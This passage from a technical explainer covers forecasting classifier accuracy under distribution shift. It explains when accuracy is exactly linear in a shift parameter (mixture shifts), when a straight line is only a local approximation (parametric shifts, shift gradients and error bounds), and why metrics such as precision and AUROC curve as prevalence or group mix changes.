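# Stress tests along a shift parameter: forecasting how classifiers perform in deployment, and where linear extrapolation fails

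## What is a stress test along a shift parameter?

A stress test along a shift parameter measures how a trained classifier's performance changes as the test data move away from its training data in numbered steps. The classifier stays fixed, and the shift parameter is the step number. If accuracy falls by about the same amount at every step, the tester can extend a straight line through the measurements to forecast accuracy on untested data, including the data the classifier will meet in use. The reliability of the forecast depends mostly on what the shift parameter represents.

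### Classifiers and distributions

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and guesses its label $y$, such as "toucan" or "sepsis". A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores the guess. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and accuracy is 1 minus its average. Other losses, such as cross-entropy, also penalise misplaced confidence, so a classifier's loss can get worse while its accuracy stays the same.

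A distribution $P$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label. The original distribution is the source of the training data. Developers hold back a random part of those data and measure in-distribution accuracy on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this check amounts to a guarantee only about future data from $P$. Any other test distribution is a shifted distribution, and accuracy on it is out-of-distribution accuracy. The deployment distribution, which the classifier meets in use, is usually a shifted one, and labelled examples from it are often scarce. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) describe a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia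 and 61% in Maryland.

One cause of such drops is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in training but may not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink will be missing when a clinic uses the network on lesions that no doctor has seen yet.

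Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy but different behaviour under shift, a condition called underspecification. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs designed to probe a behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not reveal. D'Amour and colleagues review three designs.

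A stratified test splits the ordinary test set by some feature. The same team computed the accuracy of a skin-condition classifier separately for each skin type. This needs no new images, only annotations, but some groups can be too small to give a reliable estimate, as was the case for one skin type with 109 images.

In a shifted test, the tester defines a new distribution $P'$ and measures average performance on it. The tester can build $P'$ by applying a transformation $T$, such as adding noise to photographs, to every input and keeping the label, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(T(x), y)$. The tester can also collect data differently, for instance with a type of retinal camera not used for the training data. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares simulated changes, such as a change of scanner, with real shifted data.

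A contrastive test pairs a single input with an altered copy and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, which should not change the predicted sentiment. Such a test can catch a problem that average accuracy hides. If an alteration corrects as many predictions as it makes wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the classifier is responding to something it should ignore.

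### From one shifted test to a sweep

A single shifted test yields one accuracy, at $P'$. It gives no indication of what half as much shift would do, or twice as much. For that the tester needs a whole family of distributions with a number attached to each. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, define such a family as a set of distributions $P_\delta$, where the index $\delta$ ranges over a set that includes 0 and $P_0$ is the original distribution. Here $\delta$ is the shift parameter. (The original need not sit at 0, so long as its place is known: in a sweep over product reviews by Veitch and colleagues it sits at 0.3.)

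Evaluating one fixed predictor at several values of $\delta$ is a sweep. It gives points on the curve

$$A(\delta) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_\delta}[f(x) = y],$$

and the straight-line forecast is $A(\delta) \approx A(0) + b\,\delta$, where $b$ is the robustness slope. If accuracy is 90% at $\delta = 0$ and 84% at $\delta = 2$, the slope is −3 points per unit and the line predicts 78% at $\delta = 4$. The arithmetic is trivial. Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the family, and very different things can serve as $\delta$.

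The shift parameter can be **the proportion of a group** in the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat a data distribution as a mixture $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$ in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. Each $P_d$ describes one domain, such as a hospital or a region, and $q_d$ is its share. A mixture shift changes the shares but not the $P_d$. In one example, a classifier of land use from satellite images has an accuracy of 55.3% on images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa. The share of African images can serve as the shift parameter, and a stratified test supplies the accuracies needed for this kind of sweep.

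**The rate at which hospitals order a laboratory test.** Thams and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a certain test, and the result if there is one. The order is itself evidence, because doctors tend to test people who seem ill. Write $\eta(a, y)$ for the log-odds of an order (the logarithm of the chance of a test divided by the chance of none) for a patient of age $a$ and disease status $y$. The shifted distribution sets

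$$P_\delta(\text{test} \mid a, y) = \sigma(\eta(a, y) + \delta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

In this parametric shift, one conditional distribution changes while the patients and the prevalence of the disease stay the same. In their simulation, which leaves out age, doctors test 27% of healthy and 73% of sick patients at $\delta = 0$. By the formula, $\delta = 1$ raises those rates to 50% and 88%. Equal steps in $\delta$ therefore change the testing rate by different amounts, so a relation that looks linear in one will generally be nonlinear in the other.

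**The strength of image blur.** Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, apply 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset, each at five levels of severity. Four of the 15 are blurs, such as the motion blur of a moving camera. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, is for testing existing networks, and its severity level can serve as a shift parameter, with 0 for the clean image. Severity is a rougher parameter than log-odds, because going from level 1 to 2 may not add the same amount of blur as going from 4 to 5. The benchmark's main score adds up a network's errors over the five levels and divides by the same sum for an older network, AlexNet, so it doesn't show how error changes with severity. The top of the scale may also be unusable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out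 level 5 because the corruption often obscures the object, and a fall in accuracy on such images reveals little about the classifier.

### Three straight lines that are easy to confuse

Papers on distribution shift contain many plots of accuracy with a straight line through the points, but these plots do not all show the same relationship. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check what a single point represents.

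In a sweep, each point shows the same classifier's performance on a different test distribution, and the horizontal axis is the shift parameter. The slope of the line describes how the classifier's performance changes with the parameter, and the line can be used to forecast its performance at other shifts.

If the developer retrains the classifier with new seeds and sweeps every copy, the resulting lines can fan out widely. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times, changing only the seed. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six word error rates lay within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they spread over 8.57 points, and the copy with the best audiobook score had the highest error rate. The experiment covered only one shift and did not include a sweep, but it suggests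 that a slope from one copy is poor evidence about the next copy.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other. The shift is the same for every point in a plot. For 1,060 models trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and tested on a re-collected version of it, a straight line fits almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$) when both accuracies are transformed by the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (the probit scale). Such a line helps predict, for example, how much better the next model will be on this particular shifted set if it is two points better on the original data.

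A line of this kind doesn't help predict performance under a larger shift. A hundred classifiers could lie exactly on such a line at every value of $\delta$ even though the performance of each one collapses between $\delta = 2$ and $\delta = 3$. Conversely, each classifier's performance could decline linearly with $\delta$, at its own rate, while a plot of the whole group at any one shift showed no pattern.

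### Familiar inputs in new proportions, and new inputs

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Some shifts leave the support alone. When a hospital starts testing more people, every record it now produces could have appeared before, only with a different probability. Thams and colleagues prove that this holds throughout their family of shifts. It has a convenient consequence: the tester can estimate performance at $\delta$ without collecting anything new, by reweighting the original test set,

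$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{0}[w_\delta\, \ell], \qquad w_\delta = P_\delta / P_0.$$

If a kind of patient is three times as common under the shift, each such patient counts three times. The estimate becomes noisy for large shifts because a few examples get most of the weight.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) note in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that reweighting can change how often events occur in the data but cannot evaluate situations the data do not contain. Their example is emergency department records, which cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department. Similarly, ImageNet surely has some blurry photographs, but no reweighting of them will reproduce level 4 motion blur on every class, so the tester has to create the blurred images.

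Koh and colleagues draw the same distinction between subpopulation shift, where the test domains all appear in training but in different proportions, and domain generalization, where the test domains are absent from training. They acknowledge that the distinction is blurry in practice, since a domain may be present in training but extremely rare.

Real shifts also tend to do several things at once. Cai and colleagues split the drop from an original distribution $P$ to a target $Q$ with the help of a third distribution of inputs, $S$, concentrated on inputs that are common in both. Writing $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the expected loss at input $x$ under each distribution,

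$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

In the employment case, the first term is large if Maryland has more of the people whose employment the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia. The middle term is large if the same kind of person has different job prospects in the two states. The last term covers people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia. Reweighting the West Virginia data by demographics can account for a change in the mix of familiar people, but not for a change in their job prospects or for the model's performance on people missing from that data.

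Whether a prediction interpolates or extrapolates is a separate question from whether the inputs resemble the training data, though people often confuse the two. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) defines extrapolation by the range covered in training, so recognising an object at an unfamiliar angle counts as extrapolation. For a line fitted through a sweep, the relevant range is the parameter values that the tester tried. Predicting accuracy at blur level 3 from levels 2 and 4 is therefore interpolation, even if training contained nothing like those images. If laboratory-test sweeps stopped at $\delta = 2$, predicting accuracy at $\delta = 5$ is extrapolation, even though every input is familiar.

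A fitted line predicts less accurately at the ends of the range, where it has data on only one side. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports an experiment that withheld each of five parameter settings in turn and predicted the result there from the other four. The median error was 8 to 9% of the data's range for the inner settings and about 17% for the two at the ends. The parameter was the strength of an intervention inside a network, not a change in test data, so the twofold difference is only an illustration.

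### What a forecast needs

A forecast of deployment performance requires a shift parameter $\delta$, a measured relation $A(\delta)$ between that parameter and accuracy, and a belief about the value of $\delta$ in deployment. If the probability distribution $\pi(\delta)$ expresses that belief, the expected accuracy is $\int A(\delta)\,\pi(\delta)\,d\delta$. When $A$ is linear with slope $b$ over the range that $\pi$ covers, this reduces to $A(0) + b\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]$, so the forecast depends only on the mean of $\pi$, whereas a curved $A$ makes it depend on the spread as well.

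It is sometimes easy to estimate where a deployment will fall on the shift axis. Subbaswamy and colleagues compare two hospitals with similar patients, where one ordered a certain test for 11% of patients and the other for 23%. That gap would be a shift of about 0.9 in log-odds if all patients had started with the same odds of a test, and somewhat more if their odds varied. A count of orders from the new hospital would be enough to place it on the axis, without any confirmed diagnoses. There is no comparable count for how blurry next year's photographs will be.

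A measured change in the data does not settle the question either. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same observed shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs, and that estimating the effect on the model requires knowing which. A general-purpose measure of distance from the training data cannot replace that knowledge. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting models, cites several studies in which the size of a shift was not consistently related to a model's loss.

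Deployment may also differ from training in ways the chosen parameter does not describe. Thams and colleagues warn that their method will then give results that are too optimistic. For example, a hospital that orders more tests may also have switched laboratories, and a sweep over ordering rates would not include that change.

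## When is accuracy exactly linear in the shift parameter?

Accuracy is exactly linear in the shift parameter when the parameter is the share of one fixed population in the test data. This follows from how averages work, so it holds for any classifier.

### Mixing two populations

Take two distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, such as the patients of two hospitals, and build test data in which a fraction $\lambda$ comes from the second:

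$$P_\lambda = (1-\lambda)P_0 + \lambda P_1.$$

Write $R_0$ and $R_1$ for a fixed predictor's expected loss on each population. The expected loss on the mixed data is an average over examples, of which a fraction $\lambda$ now comes from $P_1$, so

$$R(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)R_0 + \lambda R_1 = R_0 + \lambda(R_1 - R_0).$$

Two measurements at different values of $\lambda$ determine the whole line, and neither value has to be 0 or 1. If the error rate is 12% at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 18% at $\lambda = 0.5$, the slope is 20 points per unit, so the error rate is 8% on the first population alone and 28% on the second. The derivation assumes that the loss scores one example at a time, as the 0–1 loss and cross-entropy do, and that the classifier, $P_0$ and $P_1$ stay the same while $\lambda$ changes.

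With several groups, accuracy is a weighted sum of the group accuracies $A_g$, with the shares $q_g$ as weights:

$$A(q) = \sum_g q_g A_g.$$

A tester who has measured each $A_g$ can compute accuracy for any mix of the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. It has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a standard classifier's accuracy on Waterbirds was 98.1% with the groups in their training proportions, 88.1% with equal proportions and 70.7% on the worst group alone. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the worst mix is always a single group, because a weighted average can't fall below its smallest member, so this classifier's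 accuracy can't fall below 70.7% on any mix of these four groups.

Accuracy is linear in the shares, but it need not be linear in other measures of shift. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* also gives the worst accuracy over all mixes within a distance $\delta$ of equal shares: 84.3% at $\delta = 0.05$, 82.7% at 0.1, 80.5% at 0.2 and 76.7% at 0.5. Each doubling of the distance multiplies the drop from 88.1% by about 1.4, as expected when the distance grows with the square of the change in shares. A line through the first two figures would predict 69.9% at $\delta = 0.5$, almost 7 points too low.

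### The product-review sweep

To test a causal theory of robustness, Veitch and colleagues varied the strength of a spurious association in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict a yes-or-no label from a review's text. The spurious feature was the review's sentiment, which they approximated by its star rating, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. In one task the label was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and in the other it was whether enough readers had voted the review helpful.

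The shift parameter $\gamma$ is the probability that label and sentiment agree, meaning a "yes" for a positive review or a "no" for a negative one. In training $\gamma$ was 0.3, so label and sentiment disagreed 70% of the time, and a classifier could improve its accuracy by predicting the opposite of the sentiment. The team measured accuracy on test sets with other values of $\gamma$, keeping the labels balanced so that guessing would always score 50%.

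The accuracy of ordinary BERT fell steeply as $\gamma$ rose, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance at $\gamma = 0.8$. The team also trained versions with a regulariser that penalised predictions for varying with sentiment. With the right penalty for the task, these versions were much more accurate than ordinary BERT at high $\gamma$ but somewhat less accurate at 0.3. The right penalty for the tag task compared positive and negative reviews that shared a label, while the one for the helpfulness task compared all positive reviews with all negative ones.

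If each test set is a mixture of reviews where label and sentiment agree and reviews where they disagree, the formula for two populations gives

$$A(\gamma) = \gamma\, a_{\text{agree}} + (1-\gamma)\, a_{\text{disagree}}.$$

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a classifier gets 70% of the agreeing reviews right and 95% of the disagreeing ones. Its accuracy is $0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.875$ at $\gamma = 0.3$ and $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.75$ at $\gamma = 0.8$. A developer with labelled examples of both kinds could compute the accuracy at $\gamma = 0.8$ without building a test set at that value.

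There are four groups here, since agreeing and disagreeing reviews can each be positive or negative. Two groups are enough because half the reviews are positive at every $\gamma$, and both kinds always split evenly between positive and negative. If the share of positive reviews also changed, $a_{\text{agree}}$ would change with it, and the tester would need the formula for four groups.

The penalty for the tag task can flatten the line, whose slope is $a_{\text{agree}} - a_{\text{disagree}}$. If predictions do not depend on sentiment once the label is given, the classifier is equally accurate on positive and negative reviews of tagged products, and likewise for untagged ones. Then $a_{\text{agree}}$ and $a_{\text{disagree}}$ are equal, so the slope is zero. A classifier with 82% accuracy at every $\gamma$ would be less accurate than the one in the example at $\gamma = 0.3$ and more accurate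 at any $\gamma$ above 0.52.

### When the groups change their contents

For the tag task, Veitch and colleagues set $\gamma$ by taking random subsets of the reviews. The reviews within each of the four groups are a random sample from the same pool for every value of $\gamma$, so only the group proportions differ between test sets. The formula is therefore exact here, apart from sampling noise.

Accuracy is not exactly linear in $\gamma$ for the helpfulness task, where the team set $\gamma$ by changing what counted as helpful. A review was "helpful" if its votes exceeded a threshold, with separate thresholds for positive and negative reviews. The team chose the threshold for positive reviews so that about 30% of them passed at $\gamma = 0.3$ and about 80% at $\gamma = 0.8$. As $\gamma$ rises, this threshold falls and the group of positive, helpful reviews includes reviews with fewer votes,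 so there is no reason to expect accuracy on that group to stay constant. The procedure also drops some reviews without votes and flips some labels near the threshold to reach the target.

Leaving those two adjustments aside, the shape of the curve is easy to derive. Rank the positive reviews by votes, from $u = 0$ for the most to $u = 1$ for the fewest, and let $h(u)$ be the probability that the classifier predicts "helpful" at rank $u$. Its accuracy on positive reviews is

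$$\int_0^{\gamma} h(u)\,du + \int_{\gamma}^{1} \big(1 - h(u)\big)\,du, \qquad \text{with slope } 2h(\gamma) - 1.$$

The slope depends only on the reviews at the threshold, because only their labels change. If the classifier has learned to recognise helpful reviews, $h$ falls as votes get scarcer, so the slope falls as $\gamma$ rises. The same argument applies to negative reviews. A line fitted at low $\gamma$ will then overestimate accuracy at high $\gamma$.

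The contents of a group can also change while its definition stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up about 1% of the data. With Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the usual split. Jo, Kim and Chae then changed the split so that the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. After retraining, worst-group accuracy fell to 59.8%, while average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

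This comparison suggests how large the error can be, although the retraining means it is not a sweep of one fixed predictor. If blond men are the worst group in both cases, a forecast based on the 89.3% would be about 15 points too high for a population in which half the people are blond men with glasses. The effect was much smaller when Jo and colleagues put only waterfowl in the rare group of Waterbirds for training and only seabirds for testing. Worst-group accuracy was then 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the usual split with corrected labels.

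### Metrics that are not linear

Some common metrics are not averages over examples, and these can curve even in a perfect mixture. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct: for a fraud detector, the share of alarms that turn out to be fraud. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write it as a function of the prevalence $\eta$, the share of positive cases in the data:

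$$\text{precision}(\eta) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\eta}{\text{TPR}\cdot\eta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\eta)}.$$

TPR, the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake. Neither changes when only the prevalence does. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
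|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.15 |

A line through the first two precision values predicts 0.41 at 1% prevalence, about five times the true value. Accuracy stays at 0.90 throughout, so a sweep of accuracy would not reveal that most alarms had become false. The numerator and denominator of the precision formula are each linear in $\eta$, so the tester can forecast them separately and then divide.

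F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is curved too. Brabec and colleagues show that a change in prevalence can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1. For example, a more cautious classifier than the one in the table, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.01, has the lower F1 at 50% prevalence (0.75 against 0.90) but the higher F1 at 1% (0.46 against 0.15).

A shift in prevalence can also make a new method look better than it is. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a diabetes dataset in which the condition was more common in the test population than in training. At a fixed decision threshold, a new method appeared to improve F1 by 0.089, but the improvement vanished once the baseline's threshold was chosen on the training population. Precision averaged equally over the classes also depends on prevalence. *A Closer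 Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that the precision for one class depends on how many examples of the other classes the classifier wrongly assigns to it, and that number changes with their prevalence.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Changing the prevalence alone leaves it unchanged. Changing the mix of groups within each class does not. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, decompose AUROC into a sum over pairs of groups, in which the weight of each pair is the product of two shares. In the review example, let $x_{+-}$ be the probability that a positive review labelled "yes" outscores a negative review labelled "no", and define the other pairs in the same way. Then

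$$\text{AUROC}(\gamma) = \gamma^2 x_{+-} + \gamma(1-\gamma)(x_{++} + x_{--}) + (1-\gamma)^2 x_{-+}.$$

This is a quadratic, so the tester needs three measurements to determine it. It reduces to a straight line only if $x_{++} + x_{--} = x_{+-} + x_{-+}$.

Worst-group accuracy is the easiest case because it does not depend on the groups' shares. It stays constant under any mixture shift and can change only if the distribution within a group changes.

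### Reweighting one held-out set

A tester can also vary an association by reweighting. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) do this for classifiers of brain recordings (EEGs) and heart recordings (ECGs). Each classifier combines a large, fixed pretrained network with a small linear "head" that turns the network's output into a diagnosis. The researchers worry that the head may respond to how a recording was made, such as the device used, because some devices happen to record more sick patients.

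The protocol weights each held-out recording by the target frequency of its combination of diagnosis and device, relative to that combination's frequency in the held-out data. One set of weights keeps the association the head was trained on ("aligned"), another removes it ("independent") and a third inverts it ("reversed"). The overall share of each diagnosis and each device stays fixed, so only the association between them changes. The held-out data must contain every combination the tester wants to include.

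For the EEGs, the team created the shortcut deliberately. An EEG measures voltages relative to a reference, and the team computed every recording with three different references. They trained one head on data in which a single reference accounted for 60% of the abnormal recordings, and a control head on data in which reference and diagnosis were unrelated. In one set of networks, the first head's AUROC was 0.825 with the association aligned, 0.732 with it removed and 0.628 with it reversed. The control head's was 0.769 in all three settings. The references' shares changed by equal amounts at each step, and the first head's AUROC fell by 9.3 and then 10.4 points, so the relation is close to linear, with the slight bend that a quadratic allows. When the team removed the part of the network's output that encoded the reference, the first head scored 0.766 in all three settings.

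The ECG test used an association already in the data. At one site, 82% of recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. With a head trained on this natural association, the AUROC of a pretrained network called ECGFounder fell from 0.943 (aligned) to 0.878 (reversed). It also fell with the control head, from 0.936 to 0.895, probably because the devices had recorded different kinds of patients in different years. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore count only the difference between the two drops, about 2.3 points, as reliance on the association. A forecast of performance under the reversed association should still use the full drop of 6.5 points, whatever its cause.

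### Estimation error when a group is rare

Even if the relation is exactly linear, the tester has to estimate the line from a finite sample. Suppose the held-out data contain 1,900 reviews where label and sentiment disagree and only 100 where they agree, with accuracies of 95% and 70% as before. The standard error of accuracy is about 0.5 points for the large group and 4.6 for the small one. At the data's own proportions ($\gamma = 0.05$), the standard error of overall accuracy is also about 0.5 points, because the small group has little weight. At $\gamma = 0.8$ it rises to 3.7 points, because those 100 reviews get 80% of the weight.

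The best protection is to collect more of the rare group for testing than its natural share. In the Waterbirds training data, the smallest group had 56 of 4,795 images. For the test set, Sagawa and colleagues placed equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, then reported an average of the group accuracies weighted by the training proportions. They could choose the group sizes because they composed the images themselves, whereas with CelebA they were limited to the blond men already in the dataset.

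A tester without group labels has only the overall accuracy at two values of $\gamma$, and the forecast can then have a larger error. If the two values are 0.3 and 0.4, the forecast for 0.8 is $5A(0.4) - 4A(0.3)$. If the test sets are independent and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the forecast has a standard error of 6.4 points. Measuring at values further apart reduces this error.

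Precision is especially sensitive when positives are rare, because it then depends on a small false-positive rate (FPR). Brabec and colleagues note that with 10,000 negative examples and an FPR of 0.001, the FPR estimate is based on only 10 false positives. In their example, the true-positive rate is 0.6 ± 0.06 and the FPR is 0.001 ± 0.0001. The possible precision values then span at most 0.10 at any prevalence. If the uncertainty in the FPR grows to ±0.0005, they can span 0.31.

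The same paper advises against discarding data to reach a target prevalence. In one experiment, a network was used to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up one in a thousand of the ImageNet validation images. To estimate precision at a prevalence of one in a hundred, the team randomly discarded most of the other images, leaving 5,000, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves varied considerably across the repeats. Keeping all the images and adjusting precision with the formula avoids this source of noise.

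A common check on the noise from reweighting is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same margin of error. In the ECG test by Mussabayeva and colleagues, each round used roughly 1,800 recordings. Under the reversed association, the effective sample size was as low as 756 and the largest weight was 5.31 times the average. The rarest combination of device and diagnosis still had at least 83 recordings in every round. In a subset with human-validated diagnoses, the rarest combination had as few as seven recordings, and the team used that subset only as a secondary check.

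## When is a straight line only a local approximation?

A straight line is only a local approximation when the shift changes a parameter of the process that generates the data, such as the log-odds of a laboratory test or the mean of a measurement. Under such a parametric shift, the weight of each kind of example generally doesn't change in proportion to the shift parameter $\delta$, as it would under a mixture shift, so the expected loss follows a curve. The tangent at $\delta = 0$ is accurate nearby and gets worse further out, at a rate that depends on the curvature. A tester can estimate both the slope and the curvature at $\delta = 0$ from the original data alone.

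### Changing one conditional distribution

Thams and colleagues define parametric shifts for a variable $W$ whose distribution, given other variables $Z$, belongs to a conditional exponential family:

$$P(W \mid Z) = g(W)\exp\big(\eta(Z)\,T(W) - h(\eta(Z))\big).$$

The sufficient statistic $T(W)$ is the function of $W$ through which the parameter $\eta$ acts. The baseline $g$ is fixed, and $h$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the laboratory example, $W$ is 1 if a doctor orders the test and 0 otherwise, $Z$ contains the patient's age and disease status, $T(W) = W$, and $\eta$ is the log-odds of an order. Normal and Poisson distributions also fit this form. The form places no restriction on a yes-or-no variable, because $\eta(Z)$ can be any function of $Z$.

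A $\delta$-perturbation replaces $\eta(Z)$ with $\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta)$, where $s$ is smooth in $\delta$ and $s(Z;0) = 0$, and leaves the other conditional distributions unchanged. The simplest choice is a uniform change, $s = \delta$. With two parameters, $s = \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y$ allows separate changes in testing for healthy patients ($Y = 0$) and sick patients ($Y = 1$).

Thams and colleagues argue for shifting the log-odds instead of the probability because adding the same amount to two probabilities can be a much bigger change for one than for the other. Adding ten percentage points to 60% is a modest rise, but adding them to 0.01% multiplies the probability by about a thousand.

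### Slope and curvature from the original data

Take $s = \delta$. The probability of an example depends on $\delta$ only through $P_\delta(W \mid Z)$. The derivative of the logarithm of that probability is $T(W) - h'(\eta(Z) + \delta)$, and in an exponential family $h'$ equals the mean of $T(W)$ given $Z$. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell \cdot \big(T(W) - \mathbb{E}_\delta[T(W) \mid Z]\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\mathrm{cov}_\delta(\ell, T(W) \mid Z)\big].$$

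A small increase in $\delta$ adds weight to examples whose $T(W)$ is above average for their $Z$ and removes weight from those below. The expected loss rises if the examples that gain weight have higher loss than those that lose it, which is what the covariance measures. The covariance has to be conditional on $Z$ because the shift does not change the distribution of $Z$. Doctors test sick patients more often, so a plain comparison of tested and untested patients would mix the effect of the test with the effect of being sick.

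At $\delta = 0$ this derivative is the shift gradient, $\mathrm{SG}^1$. Differentiating again gives the shift Hessian,

$$\mathrm{SG}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell, \epsilon^2 \mid Z)\big], \qquad \epsilon = T(W) - \mathbb{E}[T(W) \mid Z],$$

which is positive if the loss tends to be higher where $T(W)$ is far from its expected value in either direction. Together they give the second-order approximation

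$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta\,\mathrm{SG}^1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\,\mathrm{SG}^2.$$

With several shift parameters, $\mathrm{SG}^1$ becomes a vector and $\mathrm{SG}^2$ a matrix. To estimate them, Thams and colleagues fit one model to predict the loss from $Z$ and another to predict $T(W)$ from $Z$, then average products of the residuals. This requires the classifier's loss on each original example, but no shifted data or access to the classifier itself.

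The formulas are simple for a yes-or-no variable. Let $p(Z)$ be the probability that $W = 1$, and let $G(Z)$ be the expected loss when $W = 1$ minus the expected loss when $W = 0$. Then

$$\mathrm{SG}^1 = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)\,G], \qquad \mathrm{SG}^2 = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)(1-2p)\,G].$$

If doctors order the test half the time for every kind of patient, the curvature at $\delta = 0$ is zero and the line stays accurate for larger shifts.

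### The error bound

Write $C(u)$ for the curvature of the expected loss at shift $u$, so that $C(0) = \mathrm{SG}^2$. For a single shift parameter, the bound that Thams and colleagues prove on the error of the quadratic is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] - \text{quadratic}\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 \sup_{0 \le t \le 1} \big|C(t\delta) - C(0)\big|.$$

The quadratic is accurate as long as the curvature stays close to its starting value. For a straight line with slope $\mathrm{SG}^1$, the same argument (Taylor's theorem) bounds the error by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \sup |C(t\delta)|$, which for a given $\delta$ is small only if the curvature itself is small.

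Computing the bound for the quadratic exactly would require the loss on distributions that the tester hasn't sampled. The line's error can be bounded without those losses when $W$ is a yes-or-no variable and the loss is the 0–1 loss. In that case $G$ lies between −1 and 1, and $p(1-p)|1-2p|$ never exceeds 0.0963, so the line's error is at most about $4.8\,\delta^2$ percentage points. That is 1.2 points at $\delta = 0.5$, 4.8 at $\delta = 1$ and 19 at $\delta = 2$. If the slope is well estimated, the line is therefore accurate enough for almost any purpose at a shift of half a unit in log-odds, whatever the classifier. By $\delta = 2$ the bound is too loose to be much use.

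In some models, the quadratic approximation is exact for shifts of any size. Thams and colleagues show this for squared-error loss when all the variables are linear functions of one another plus noise, the predictor is linear, and the shift changes the mean of a normal variable with no causes in the model. They also consider a nonlinear case with a standard normal input $x$, a true function $f_0$ and a predictor $f$. The approximation is again exact if $f$ differs from $f_0$ by a constant. It can be poor if the size of the predictor's error at $x$ poorly predicts its error at $x + \delta$, which is a common concern with unfamiliar inputs.

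### The laboratory test

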